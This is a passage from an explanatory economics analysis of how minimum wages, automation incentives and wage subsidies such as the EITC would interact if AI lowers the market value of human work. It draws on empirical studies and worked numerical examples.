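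High wages were only part of East Germany's problem. East Germans switched to western goods as soon as they could buy them, trade with the Soviet bloc collapsed, and many factories were obsolete. Lower wages would have kept some of these plants open for longer, but nobody can say how many jobs that would have saved, because no comparable region went through the same upheaval without the wage increases. A deep fall in the value of work caused by AI would have a similar mixture of causes, since demand for people's work would drop for reasons unrelated to the wage floor.

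The United States made a smaller increase during a recession, raising the federal minimum wage from $5.15 to $7.25 in three steps between 2007 and 2009. Clemens and Wither, in *The Minimum Wage and the Great Recession*, estimated that minimum wage increases in the late 2000s, which averaged 30% across the country, reduced the share of the population with jobs by 0.7 percentage points. That is about 1.6 million jobs, and roughly a sixth of the total fall in that share during and after the recession.

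For this estimate, they compared states where the whole federal increase took effect with states whose own minimum wages were already higher. Within each group, they also compared workers whom the increase affected directly with workers who earned slightly more, as the 2016 version of the paper explains. The second comparison would have removed the effect of a recession that hurt all low-paid workers in a state equally.

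Zipperer objected that the recession's collapse in house building hit the lowest-paid workers hardest in the states where the federal minimum wage increase mattered most. Clemens defended the result in a reply, also called *The Minimum Wage and the Great Recession*. The dispute is difficult to settle because the increase and the collapse in house building would produce the same pattern of job losses.

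In 2009 the new minimum of $7.25 was only about 45% of the national median wage, well within the range where most studies of better years find small job losses. Even if Clemens and Wither's estimate is somewhat too high, it suggests that a moderate floor can eliminate many more jobs when employers' demand for work is falling and the gap between the wage and the value of work is shrinking.

### An exemption for some disabled workers

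Since 1938, US law has let employers with a federal certificate pay some disabled workers less than the minimum wage. Under section 14(c) of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the employer compares a worker's output with that of an experienced worker without a disability doing the same task, and sets pay in proportion. If the usual wage for the task is $16 and the worker produces a quarter as much, the employer may pay $4, which is also the value of the example worker's hour in the deep fall. Many of these employers are nonprofit workshops that also receive public money to provide training and care.

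New Hampshire, Alaska and Maryland are among the states that have ended the exemption. For a worker earning $4 an hour, this raises the legal minimum several-fold. If employers compared only wages and output, nearly all such jobs would end. But public agencies pay for many of these placements, and they can instead pay for job coaches who help people find and keep ordinary work. Maryland also phased out the exemption over four years. Employment afterward therefore depends on public budgets and support services as well as on the wage floor, and the effect of ending the exemption is much less settled than the results in Denmark.

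The comparison with workers displaced by AI has other limits. A timed test measures someone's output at one task, with whatever equipment and help the employer provides. A person who packs boxes slowly may do well in a job that nobody has offered them, and the market value of their output doesn't measure their worth as a person. Low expectations have long kept many disabled people out of ordinary work, and many oppose the exemption as discrimination, whatever its effect on the number of jobs.

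### How losses grow as the floor passes the value of work

Suppose a town has 100 jobs, and the value of an hour's work in them ranges evenly from $15 to $35. Everyone has a reservation wage of $8, like the example worker, and prices don't change. A $15 floor would then eliminate no jobs. The table shows what happens if AI lowers the value of work in every job by the same percentage.

| Fall in the value of work | New range of values | Jobs the $15 floor ends | Jobs worth too little for anyone to take |
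|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15.00 to $35.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | $13.50 to $31.50 | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | $11.25 to $26.25 | 25 | 0 |
| 40% | $9.00 to $21.00 | 50 | 0 |
| 60% | $6.00 to $14.00 | 75 | 25 |
| 80% | $3.00 to $7.00 | 0 | 100 |

The losses accelerate at first, because each further fall pushes a larger share of jobs below $15. The floor does the most damage in the middle of the table, where much of the work is worth more than $8 but less than $15. After an 80% fall, the floor does no damage unless people have no other income, because those who do would refuse the work even if the law allowed it.

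The evidence for this acceleration is suggestive. In Castillo-Freeman and Freeman's industry data, the elasticity was slightly positive before 1974, when committees set floors that each industry could afford, and −0.91 afterward. That contrast disappears under Krueger's weighting. In American Samoa, about 80% of cannery workers earned within 50 cents of the minimum before the increases began. When so many similar jobs depend on one company's decision, they are more likely to be lost all at once than gradually.

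How people lose work varies with the alternatives open to employers. Danish employers had younger workers available, and many 18-year-olds lost their existing jobs. The cannery in American Samoa could move, so it closed. Among the employers GAO surveyed there, those with 93% of the workers froze hiring between 2007 and 2009, while those with 24% laid off hourly staff. Weighted by workforce, most employers that froze hiring did not give the wage floor as the main reason, but most that laid people off did. In Puerto Rico, low-wage industries shrank while others grew slightly, and many people without work left the island.

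Migration did much to limit the hardship in Puerto Rico and East Germany, because wages and job prospects were better elsewhere in the same country. It would also help if AI reduced the value of work in only some regions. If the value of work fell everywhere, people who lost their jobs would remain without work instead of moving away.

Governments and employers also tend to retreat from floors that are far too high. Congress abandoned the federal minimum in Puerto Rico within two years of introducing it. In the East German metal industry, employers canceled planned wage increases in 1993, and after a strike the two sides agreed on a slower schedule. Congress has repeatedly delayed increases in American Samoa, where the cannery minimum is now $6.36, according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage*. On the schedule in GAO's 2020 report, it will not reach $7.25 until 2033. The measured job losses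 therefore come partly from floors that had already been relaxed, and they probably understate the losses if a government held a $15 minimum in place while the value of work kept falling.

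## Do wage floors speed up the replacement of workers by machines?

A wage floor raises the cost of employing people but not the cost of machines, so it can lead employers to automate work they would otherwise have paid someone to do.

### When a machine pays

An employer saves money by automating a job when the machine's cost per hour of equivalent work is below the wage. Suppose a machine that can do the example worker's job costs $90,000. Depreciation and interest cost 20% and 7% of that price each year, or $24,300, and upkeep brings the total to $30,000. Each year the machine does as much work as she does in 2,080 hours, a full-time year, so an hour of equivalent work costs $14.42. The employer would lose 42 cents an hour by automating at her wage of $14 but would save 58 cents an hour under a $15 floor.

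A floor can matter over a much wider range of machine costs than $14 to $15, because without one the worker would accept a wage as low as $8, her reservation wage, to keep her job.

| Machine's cost per hour of equivalent work | Who does the work without a floor | Who does the work with a $15 floor |
|---|---|---|
| $18.00 | Worker | Worker |
| $14.42 | Worker | Machine |
| $12.00 | Worker | Machine |
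| $9.00 | Worker | Machine |
| $6.00 | Machine | Machine |
| $0.50 | Machine | Machine |

The floor causes the automation whenever the machine costs between $8 and $15. Below $8, the employer would automate anyway. This assumes that employers cut pay when a machine gets cheaper, which they rarely do for existing staff. If the worker's pay stayed at $14 whatever the machine cost, the floor would cause automation only at costs between $14 and $15.

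Automation is also hard to undo. Once the employer owns the machine, running it costs only the $5,700 of upkeep, or $2.74 an hour. If the government then cut the floor to $10, the worker would not get her job back until the machine wore out, unless the employer could sell it for a good price. An employer that rents an AI service by the month can switch back more easily.

### What employers have done

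Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots*, studied whether minimum wages affect robot adoption in American manufacturing. They linked customs records to confidential census data on about 240,000 single-site firms from 1992 to 2021, and counted a firm as a robot adopter once it began importing industrial robots. A 10% higher minimum wage raised adoption by about 8% relative to the average rate. If one firm in a hundred normally adopted robots, the number of adopters per 10,000 firms would rise from 100 to about 108.

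Their preferred comparison is between similar firms on opposite sides of a state border, which share a local economy but have different minimum wages. The increase in that comparison was 8.4%, according to a Fortune article, Lichtenberg (2026), *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*.

Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *What's Across the Border*, argue that comparisons of neighboring counties have a positive bias that hides job losses in restaurants. If that bias comes from faster growth on the side with the higher minimum wage, it could also inflate the robot estimates, because growing firms buy more equipment. The robot estimate is about the same in comparisons of whole states, but those could have a similar problem.

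Customs records also omit robots that firms buy from American dealers, and the sample leaves out companies with several plants, such as the big carmakers. The study does not track what happened to the workers, and a firm that buys a robot may become more productive and hire more people. In NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution*, coauthor Robert Seamans says the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful" and recommends retraining and other help for workers.

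Lichtenberg describes similar findings from abroad. In China, a higher minimum wage made firms, especially productive and privately owned ones, more likely to adopt robots between 2008 and 2012. After Germany introduced its minimum wage in 2015, plants where many people did simple, routine manual work were the most likely to respond by adopting robots. The Turkish evidence is weaker than the article suggests. In *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey*, Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun (2024) found that a 33.5% rise in the minimum wage in 2016 had no significant effect on robot adoption overall, though it did increase adoption in medium and large firms. A small workshop may not have enough repetitive work to keep a robot busy, which raises the robot's cost per hour of use.

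Many minimum-wage workers are in shops and restaurants, where industrial robots are rare but software can take over tasks such as ringing up purchases. *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (Aaronson and Phelan, 2017) compares low-wage occupations by the kind of work they involve. After minimum wage increases, employment fell in occupations that consist largely of routine mental tasks, relative to other low-wage work, with no such decline in routine manual or non-routine jobs. Cashier employment, the clearest case, fell by about 2.3% for each 10% rise in the minimum wage.

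*People Versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) used the government's household survey from 1980 to 2015 to study people with no more than a high school education. A $1 increase in the minimum wage reduced the automatable share of their jobs by about 0.43 percentage points. Low-skilled people who held automatable jobs were also more likely to be out of work or in a worse job after an increase. Older manufacturing workers did particularly badly, although minimum wage research has traditionally focused on teenagers. Lordan and Neumark judged whether a job was automatable by how routine it was, so their results show that employers cut the jobs machines could most easily do, but don't establish that a machine replaced the worker in each case.

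These losses are compatible with the near-zero effect on total low-wage employment that Cengiz and colleagues found. If a supermarket replaces two cashiers with self-checkout machines and hires two people for its deli counter, its low-wage employment stays the same. Aaronson and Phelan found offsetting growth in jobs with similar pay, and concluded in a London School of Economics blog post that automation had harmed low-wage workers much less than middle-income ones. They warned that their results covered only the short run and that automation technology was getting cheaper.

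Their follow-up, *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (2020), suggests that the offset has weakened. Since the financial crisis, minimum wage increases have eliminated routine jobs faster and across a broader range. Jobs that involve dealing with people have still grown, but no longer by enough to make up for the losses. Black and Hispanic workers and other non-Asian people of color lost more of the routine jobs and gained fewer of the new ones. From 2010 to 2018, the price of information technology fell by more than 20%. AI could weaken the offset further because it can also answer customers' questions, work that has been open to displaced routine workers.

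### Why the effect may take decades to appear

A restaurant that opened with a long counter and six tills cannot easily operate with two tills. Its owner chose the layout and equipment when wages were lower, and will probably keep both until they wear out. A new restaurant can be built around kiosks. Economists call this kind of technology "putty-clay" because a firm can shape its equipment freely before installing it but not afterward.

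An invented example shows how much a short study could miss. A town has 100 restaurants with 20 workers each, and a new wage floor raises pay by 25%. Old restaurants keep all their workers, but new ones need only 16. Each year, five old restaurants close and five new ones open.

| Years after the increase | Restaurants with the new design | Jobs lost out of 2,000 | Own-wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
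| 1 | 5 | 20 (1%) | −0.04 |
| 5 | 25 | 100 (5%) | −0.20 |
| 20 | 100 | 400 (20%) | −0.80 |

A study that ended after five years would report an elasticity close to the typical published estimate, although the eventual effect is four times as large. Detecting that the losses were growing would also be difficult. The standard error of Cengiz and colleagues' main estimate was 0.43, far more than the difference between the first and fifth years here.

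Isaac Sorkin (2015), in *Are There Long-Run Effects of the Minimum Wage?*, argues that American data could hardly have revealed the long-run effect of minimum wages. Most past increases were fixed in dollars, and inflation eroded them within a few years. An employer that expects this has little reason to redesign its business around the higher wage, so even long-term studies of such increases provide little evidence about a permanent one.

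*Industry Dynamics and the Minimum Wage* (Aaronson, French and colleagues, 2018) tests the theory on restaurants. In an ordinary model, a higher minimum wage makes more restaurants close and fewer open, but in the data both closures and openings increased. Putty-clay technology can explain this, because old restaurants that need a lot of staff become unprofitable while new ones designed for the higher wage take their customers. The paper's model also produces the small job losses that most studies find in the first years.

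*The Distributional Impact of the Minimum Wage* (Hurst, Kehoe and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to the whole American economy. In the model, employers have power over wages and workers vary widely in ability. A large increase in the minimum wage eliminates few jobs in the short run and raises the incomes of low-paid workers. In the long run it lowers their employment and income, though the full effect takes twenty years. The EITC does more for the lowest earners in the long run, and combining existing programs with a modest increase in the minimum wage does better still.

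The main weakness of this result is that nobody has observed the twenty-year effect. Hurst and colleagues chose the model's long-run flexibility to match other research on how readily firms replace one input with another, and the large losses depend on that choice. If employers can replace home care aides less easily than the average worker in that research, the model overstates the aides' losses. Sorkin's argument also implies that most existing data can do little to confirm or refute the theory. States that now raise their minimum wages automatically with prices could eventually provide a better test, because employers there have reason to expect the floors to last.

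Automation doesn't account for all of the long-run loss in the model either. A summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute mentions that firms can replace people with machines or replace less productive workers with more productive ones. The second response would hurt the example worker just as much, but another person would have her job.

The twenty-year delay is probably too long an estimate for AI, because it is based on how long equipment lasts, and a firm can start using AI for bookkeeping without replacing anything it owns. The firm still has to reorganize its records and check the system's output, but that takes months or years, not decades. The delay could remain long in kitchens, warehouses and patient care, where employers still have to buy machines and rearrange buildings.

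### Automation that saves wages but few resources

The employer in the example saves 58 cents an hour by installing the $14.42 machine under a $15 floor. The worker loses a $15 wage but gets back an hour worth $8 to her, for a net loss of $7. Together they are $6.42 worse off, because the task now uses $14.42 worth of equipment, interest and upkeep instead of $8 worth of a person's time.

The waste shrinks as machines improve. If the machine costs $9, the employer gains $6 and the worker still loses $7, a net loss of $1. Below $8, the employer gains more than the worker loses, so automation adds to total income even though she is no better off.

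Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that employers tend to automate jobs with large rents first, because that saves them the most. A worker earns a rent when her pay is higher than what she could get elsewhere or what her time is worth to her. Wage floors create rents, and so do unions and employers that pay extra to keep good staff. A job with the same tasks but lower pay survives longer, although automating it would save the economy just as much.

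"Automation and Rent Dissipation" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) estimates from American data for 1980 to 2016 that automation accounts for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups of workers. It attributes about a fifth of that to lost rents, meaning the loss of pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. It also estimates that the inefficiency of automating jobs because they pay rents offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. The evidence for lost rents is partly that, within the groups most exposed to automation, pay fell most for people near the top. This is not conclusive, because those people may have earned more for skills that the machines then made less valuable. Since minimum-wage workers are near the bottom of the pay distribution, the estimates mostly concern rents that don't come from minimum wages.

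The opposing view is that expensive labor pushes firms to invent things that make everyone richer. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) studied the Mississippi flood of 1927, after which many Black farm workers left the flooded counties for good. Landowners there, who had relied on cheap labor, mechanized their farms faster than landowners in similar counties that stayed dry. *Automating Labor* (Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2021) studied machinery makers around the world. When low-skilled wages rose by 1% in the countries where a company sold its products, it produced roughly 2% to 5% more automation inventions, but no more machinery inventions of other kinds.

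Minimum wages could have a similar effect on companies that do not employ low-paid workers themselves. A research brief from the Cato Institute suggests that software companies may invest more in automation because they expect to sell it to businesses with many minimum-wage staff.

Buying an existing machine and inventing a better one have different consequences. When a restaurant installs a kiosk that costs barely less than the workers it replaces, almost all of its saving comes out of its workers' pay. But if demand for kiosks leads manufacturers to halve the price, everybody can buy the cheaper kiosks, including restaurants in places without a wage floor. A floor could therefore waste resources at first and still bring benefits later. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, argues that costly labor encourages new technology only if the technology reduces the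 need for workers, and discourages inventions that make workers more productive because those are worth less when hiring is expensive. A high floor may therefore lead to more inventions that replace low-paid workers and fewer that help them.

The argument that higher wages encourage invention is weaker for AI than it was for farm machinery. AI companies already invest enormous sums in the hope of automating well-paid work around the world, and paying American cashiers a few extra dollars an hour will hardly change how fast AI models improve. A higher wage floor could still encourage companies to adapt those models to particular low-paid jobs, such as taking orders at a drive-through.

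### When machines become too cheap for the floor to matter

The $15 floor causes automation only while the machine costs between $8 and $15, so it brings the worker's replacement forward by the time the machine's cost takes to fall from $15 to $8. That is about 22 months if the cost halves every two years, as in Korinek and Juelfs's example, and about 12 years if it falls by 5% a year.

| Worker's reservation wage | Replacement comes earlier by, if the cost halves every two years | Replacement comes earlier by, if the cost falls 5% a year |
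|---|---|---|
| $10 (with an unconditional payment) | 14 months | 8 years |
| $8 (the running example) | 22 months | 12 years |
| $4 (with little other income) | 46 months | 26 years |

When progress is fast, the floor shortens the example worker's employment by less than two years, and her pay in that time would have been low. If the employer kept paying 70% of what her work was worth, but never less than the $8 she would accept, her pay without a floor would start at $10.50 and soon fall to $8. The floor does more harm to someone with little else to live on, who would have kept working for $5 or $6 and is replaced almost four years early.

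If AI drives the market value of a worker's labor to near zero, so that a machine does an hour of her work for 50 cents, her employer would choose the machine whether the minimum wage were $15, $7.25 or zero. The federal minimum of $7.25 would not affect her, because she would not accept a wage that low.

Most measured effects of wage floors on automation involve machines that were nowhere near that cheap. The American robot data end in 2021, before generative AI spread. In that year, fewer than 23% of American manufacturers had adopted any AI, according to survey results by McElheran and colleagues that the Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarizes. The job losses that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records up to 2026 include young software engineers, who mostly earn far more than any minimum wage, so their employers didn't need a floor to make AI worth using.

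Wage floors are more likely to affect AI adoption in jobs that pay close to the minimum, such as taking orders, basic customer service and running a till. California's $20 fast-food wage makes it possible to measure this effect, because the same chains operate in states where they can pay much less. If the chains install AI ordering in California years before they install it in Texas, the floor is speeding up replacement. If they install it everywhere at about the same time, AI ordering is already so cheap that the wage no longer affects the choice.

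## Who keeps the money from a wage subsidy?

When a government pays people extra for working, more of them look for jobs. Employers can then fill vacancies more easily and offer lower wages, so they may end up with some of the subsidy even though the government pays it to workers. The split depends on how strongly workers and employers respond to pay.

### How supply and demand divide a subsidy

Let S be the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage by which people offer more work when their take-home pay rises by 1%. Let D be the size of the elasticity of labor demand, the percentage by which employers buy more work when the wage falls by 1%. Suppose a subsidy adds s percent to workers' pay and the wage then falls by x percent. Workers take home s − x percent more, so they offer S(s − x) percent more work, while employers want Dx percent more. The wage settles where these two increases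 are equal, so x = s × S/(D + S). Employers therefore gain a share S/(D + S) of the subsidy, and workers keep the remaining D/(D + S).

The formula assumes that employers compete fully, so this calculation leaves out, for now, the gap between the example worker's $14 wage and the $20 value of her hour. Suppose everyone in her labor market starts to receive an extra $1 for each hour worked. Rothstein (2010), in *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?*, prefers a D of 0.3 and an S of 0.75 for American women. With those values, she keeps 29 cents of the dollar. Her wage falls to $13.29, she takes home $14.29, and employment rises by 1.5%. If D is 2.5 and S is 0.5, she keeps 83 cents, takes home $14.83, and employment rises by 3%.

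In this model, who receives the check makes no difference. With Rothstein's numbers, if the government paid the dollar to employers, they would compete for workers until pay reached $14.29, and an hour of work would cost them $13.29 after the subsidy.

Economists know much less about D than about S. Rothstein takes 0.3 from a survey by Daniel Hamermesh, who thought anything from 0.15 to 0.75 plausible. Studies of immigration suggest a D of 2.5 or far more, because wages fall little when many new workers arrive. Minimum wage studies suggest a smaller D. If we read the median estimate in Dube and Zipperer's collection as a D of 0.13, the worker keeps only 15 cents of each subsidy dollar. That reading would be wrong if minimum wages eliminate few jobs because employers were already underpaying people.

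### Where a dollar of the EITC goes

Rothstein used a 1993 household survey to simulate two small additions to the American tax system, each costing $1 in total. One was a larger Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and the other was a negative income tax for families with children that ended at the same income as the EITC. The negative income tax sent 44 cents of its dollar to families with no earnings.

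| Change for each $1 of spending | All women | Single mothers | Single, no children | Married mothers | Married, no children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EITC:** payment | +$1.00 | +$0.55 | $0 | +$0.45 | $0 |
| Lower or higher wages | −$0.36 | −$0.31 | −$0.23 | +$0.14 | +$0.05 |
| Less or more work | +$0.09 | +$0.35 | −$0.20 | −$0.10 | +$0.04 |
| Income after tax | +$0.73 | +$0.58 | −$0.43 | +$0.49 | +$0.09 |
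| **Negative income tax:** payment | +$1.00 | +$0.67 | $0 | +$0.33 | $0 |
| Lower or higher wages | +$0.55 | +$0.18 | +$0.17 | +$0.14 | +$0.06 |
| Less or more work | −$0.16 | −$0.23 | +$0.14 | −$0.12 | +$0.05 |
| Income after tax | +$1.39 | +$0.61 | +$0.30 | +$0.35 | +$0.12 |

The EITC draws single mothers into work, which lowers their wages. Single women without children compete for the same jobs, so their wages fall too, and some of them stop working. For each dollar spent on the credit, the women without children lose 43 cents and get no credit to make up for it. Together, the two groups lose 54 cents in wages, almost exactly what the government pays to the single mothers. Married women gain because the credit depends on family income. Many wives would reduce or end their family's credit by taking a job, so fewer of them work, and employers have to pay the others more.

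The negative income tax lets mothers work less, so employers have to raise pay to keep enough staff. Incomes therefore rise by more than the government spends. The higher wages also benefit women who receive no payment.

These are simulations with assumed elasticities, and they ignore the taxes that would pay for either program. When Rothstein let women adjust their hours as well as whether they work, the gain from the EITC rose from 73 to 93 cents, while the gain from the negative income tax stayed at $1.39. Assuming that married and single women compete for the same jobs, single mothers' incomes rise by 99 cents instead of 58, because wives who leave work reduce the competition.

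Watson (2020) finds that employers capture somewhat less of the subsidy than Rothstein estimated. Rothstein treated each labor market separately, whereas Watson let changes in one market affect the demand for workers in others. With separate markets, Watson calculates a wage loss of 37 cents per dollar of new EITC spending, almost the same as Rothstein's 36. With the links between markets, the loss falls to 28 cents and women's net earnings rise by 93 cents. Watson's *GE Incidence of EITC* gives the program's total cost as $67 billion. A loss of 28 cents per dollar across the whole program would be about $19 billion, though the true figure could differ because these estimates are for small expansions.

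The Economic Policy Institute argues that even with the wage losses, the credit is good for the people it is meant to help. In *The EITC and minimum wage work together to reduce poverty*, it calculates from Rothstein's figures that single mothers' incomes rise by $1.05 for each dollar the government pays them, compared with $2.11 if wages did not fall. But much of the $1.05 is pay for extra hours of work, so it overstates how much better off they are. The institute also cites a 2019 paper by Henrik Kleven, who argues that the EITC did not draw single mothers into work. If he is right, S is close to zero for this group, and they keep nearly the whole credit.

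### What happened to pay when credits grew

Rothstein's figures come from a model, but Leigh (2010), in *Who Benefits from the Earned Income Tax Credit?*, measured wages directly. Many American states topped up the federal EITC between 1989 and 2002. Where the credit became 10% more generous, hourly wages fell by about 5% for people who had not finished high school and by 2% for those with only a high school diploma, and did not change for college graduates. Among the high school dropouts, wages fell by about 6% for those with children and 4% for those without, although people without children got little or nothing from the credit. This supports Rothstein's finding that a subsidy lowers the wages of some workers who don't receive it.

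But Leigh's estimate of the fall in wages is too large to take literally. The federal credit was never more than 40% of earnings, so a 10% increase in the credit was worth at most 4% of a worker's pay. Only about a quarter of the dropouts with jobs were eligible, so the increase was worth at most 1% of the group's pay. In the textbook model, wages can't fall by more than the subsidy adds, but Leigh's estimate is about five times that limit. Leigh got similar numbers in several checks, including comparisons with states whose economies had followed similar paths, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

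Employers usually can't see how much EITC a worker gets, because it depends on her children and her spouse's earnings, but they can still benefit from the larger number of applicants. In the United Kingdom, employers could see each worker's credit after October 1999, when the government replaced a benefit paid directly to families with the Working Families' Tax Credit, which was more generous and came through the pay packet. *Incidence, salience, and spillovers* (Azmat, 2019) separates the effects of these two changes and finds that the payment method had a large effect on wages, while the larger amount had almost none.

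Employers cut the wages of men who claimed the credit, relative to similar men who did not, by an amount equal to 30% of the credit. The wages of both groups also fell by up to 1.7%, which gave employers another 8% of the credit, for a total of 38%. This contradicts the textbook claim that who receives the payment makes no difference to who benefits from it. Azmat suggests that an employer who would not feel entitled to a worker's welfare payment may feel entitled to a share of money that passes through the firm's payroll. A worker may also accept a lower wage if the total on the payslip looks normal.

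Italy introduced a similar credit in May 2014. Employers added €80 a month to the pay of everyone who earned between €8,000 and €24,000 a year, and a smaller amount up to €26,000. Zurla (2024), in *Firm-Level Incidence of Earned Income Tax Credits*, compared firms where very many workers qualified with firms where somewhat fewer did. Eligible workers' annual earnings fell by about 2%, or €272, in the first group relative to the second. That is close to 30% of the €960 annual credit. Most of the fall came from smaller raises and fewer promotions for existing staff. Relative earnings also fell for colleagues who earned slightly too much to qualify.

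The 30% comes from comparing more and less exposed firms, so the total share was higher if firms in both groups kept some of the credit, and lower if the less exposed firms raised pay to compete for workers. Zurla also shows why a government might still want to pay through employers. Workers did not have to apply, so about 3 million more people received the credit, worth €2.88 billion in 2015. Zurla estimates that employers kept about €846 million of that.

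### Tax cuts for employers

Sweden subsidized the employment of young workers by cutting the employer payroll tax on people aged 26 or under from 31% to 15%. The cost of employing someone at a wage of 100 kronor fell from 131 kronor to 115. If firms could easily swap a 26-year-old for a 27-year-old, full competition would raise the younger worker's wage to about 114 kronor, at which point both would cost the same. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) found no such difference in pay. An earlier version of the paper reported that none had appeared after six years.

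The share of young people with jobs rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, mainly because fewer of them left or lost their jobs. Firms that already employed many young workers received the most money, and their sales, profits, investment and number of staff increased, especially if they had previously had trouble borrowing.

These firms also raised pay for all their workers, young and old. Swedish employers therefore passed on part of the tax cut, but shared it among all staff instead of giving it only to the young workers who qualified. Comparing only young workers with slightly older colleagues would have made it look as if employers kept everything. The UK and Italian estimates avoid part of this problem because they also measure changes in the pay of people who did not qualify.

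Other payroll tax studies find that workers bear most of the cost of such taxes, which in the textbook model means they would also keep most of a subsidy. Leigh's review cites Jonathan Gruber's finding that workers in Chile bore all of a payroll tax. Gruber and Alan Krueger found that American workers paid 86% of a rise in the cost of workplace injury insurance through lower wages. Most adults work whether their pay is a little higher or lower, so S is small for a tax on everybody. The results for the EITC may differ because most of it goes to single mothers with low pay, who are more likely to start or stop working when pay changes.

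A tax credit for hiring people from particular groups can leave those workers with very little of the benefit. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Southern California studied two decades of records on food-stamp recipients in Wisconsin, the largest group whose hiring qualifies employers for the Work Opportunity Tax Credit. Most of the benefit went to firms, according to UW-Madison's *Tax credit meant to help struggling workers mostly helps employers*.

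### How a wage floor protects a subsidy

Employers capture a subsidy by paying lower wages, and a wage floor can prevent that. If the law forbids any wage below $14 in the earlier example of a $1 subsidy, with a D of 0.3 and an S of 0.75, the worker takes home $15, the whole dollar more than before. 5.4% more people now want jobs like hers, but employers have no reason to add any, because an hour of work still costs them $14. The floor therefore gives people who have jobs 71 cents an hour more than they would get without it, but prevents the 1.5% growth in employment that the subsidy would otherwise have produced.

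Lee and Saez (2012), in *Optimal minimum wage policy in competitive labor markets*, argue that this is often a good exchange and that governments should use the two policies together. In their model, a government that wants to help low-paid workers has to limit its subsidy, because a bigger one attracts more people into low-paid work, which costs money and pushes down wages. With a minimum wage in place, the government can pay a bigger subsidy without attracting more people into that work.

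The argument assumes that the people who miss out on jobs are the ones who would have gained least from them, which Lee and Saez call efficient rationing. At a take-home pay of $15, someone willing to work for $8 gains $7 from the job, and someone who would not work for less than $14.50 gains 50 cents. If luck or connections decide who is hired, the second person may get the job instead of the first. Lee and Saez show that when jobs go to applicants at random, a minimum wage adds nothing to a well-designed system of taxes and subsidies. They cite a study by Erzo Luttmer, who found no sign that jobs shifted toward people who valued them less after American states raised their minimum wages, but they describe the evidence as thin.

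Nobody has shown convincingly that minimum wages stop employers from capturing part of the EITC by paying less. Leigh found that a higher minimum wage made little difference to how far wages fell, but the data came from a period when the American minimum was low and many EITC recipients earned well above it. The Economic Policy Institute expects more protection today, since many states have raised their minimum wages and more recipients now earn close to them. A minimum wage would not have stopped the loss Zurla found in Italy, much of which came as smaller raises for people who already had jobs.

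### When a machine sets the wage

In the partial fall, the cost of AI caps the worker's wage at $12. Suppose firms can rent as many machines as they like at that price. If people offered to work for $11, firms would hire them instead of renting machines until the wage was back at $12. Labor demand is therefore flat at $12, so D is infinite and the worker's share, D/(D + S), is 1. If the government pays her a $3 subsidy, she takes home $15. Her wage stays at $12 even if the subsidy draws more people into work, because each hour they work replaces an hour of machine time that costs the same.

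Employers therefore keep none of the subsidy, but it also buys very little output. An extra hour of her work saves $12 of machine time and adds nothing else. In the deep fall it saves $4, and in the near-zero case 50 cents. The table shows what it would take for her to earn $15 an hour with no wage floor, given her reservation wage of $8.

| Cost of an hour of machine work | Wage | Subsidy for take-home pay of $15 | Her gain from the subsidy | Part of the subsidy that only makes up for her time |
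|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | $12.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $0 |
| $4.00 | $4.00 | $11.00 | $7.00 | $4.00 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | $14.50 | $7.00 | $7.50 |

At a market wage of $12 she would work anyway, so the whole $3 subsidy is a gain. At $4 she would stay home without the subsidy. The first $4 an hour of the subsidy only raises her pay to $8, the least she would work for, and a machine could do the same work for $4. She keeps the whole $11 subsidy as economists define incidence, but she is only $7 better off. This leaves out any value that she or other people place on her having a job, apart from the pay.

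A payment that lets people work less loses its effect on wages for the same reason. Kasy argues that a basic income would raise pay because employers would have to compete with the option of not working. But if the example worker and her colleagues stopped working in this case, their employers would rent more machines at $12, and the remaining workers would not get a raise. The 55 cents in higher wages that made the negative income tax so effective in Rothstein's simulation would disappear.

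Rothstein also ran the simulation with an infinite D, and the ranking of the two programs reversed. Each dollar of EITC spending raised women's after-tax incomes by $1.39, because they earned 39 cents more by working more and wages did not fall. Each dollar of the negative income tax raised them by 38 cents, because women worked less and earned 62 cents less. A dollar of either program was still worth exactly $1 to the women who received it, because no money passed to or from employers.

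That difference shrinks as the machine gets cheaper. If wages fell by 97.5%, as in the near-zero case, and hours changed by the same amounts as in the simulation, each dollar spent on the EITC would add about 1 cent of earnings, and each dollar spent on the negative income tax would reduce earnings by less than 2 cents. Both programs would raise incomes by about a dollar for each dollar spent, and who gets the money would matter far more than the programs' effects on the labor market.

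Combining a subsidy with a wage floor also works differently when demand is flat. Employers can't capture any of the subsidy, so workers don't need a floor to keep it, and Lee and Saez note that any floor above the competitive wage would then end all low-paid work. If the floor is $15 an hour and a machine can do a worker's job for $12, only a subsidy of at least $3 an hour paid to her employer can save the job. All $3 reaches her, because the employer pays her $15 for work worth $12 and breaks even. If the government paid $5 to be safe, competing firms would bid her wage up to $17, so the government would spend more than it needed to but employers would gain nothing. Under a floor, then, it does matter who receives the check, and the government needs to know roughly what the work is worth.

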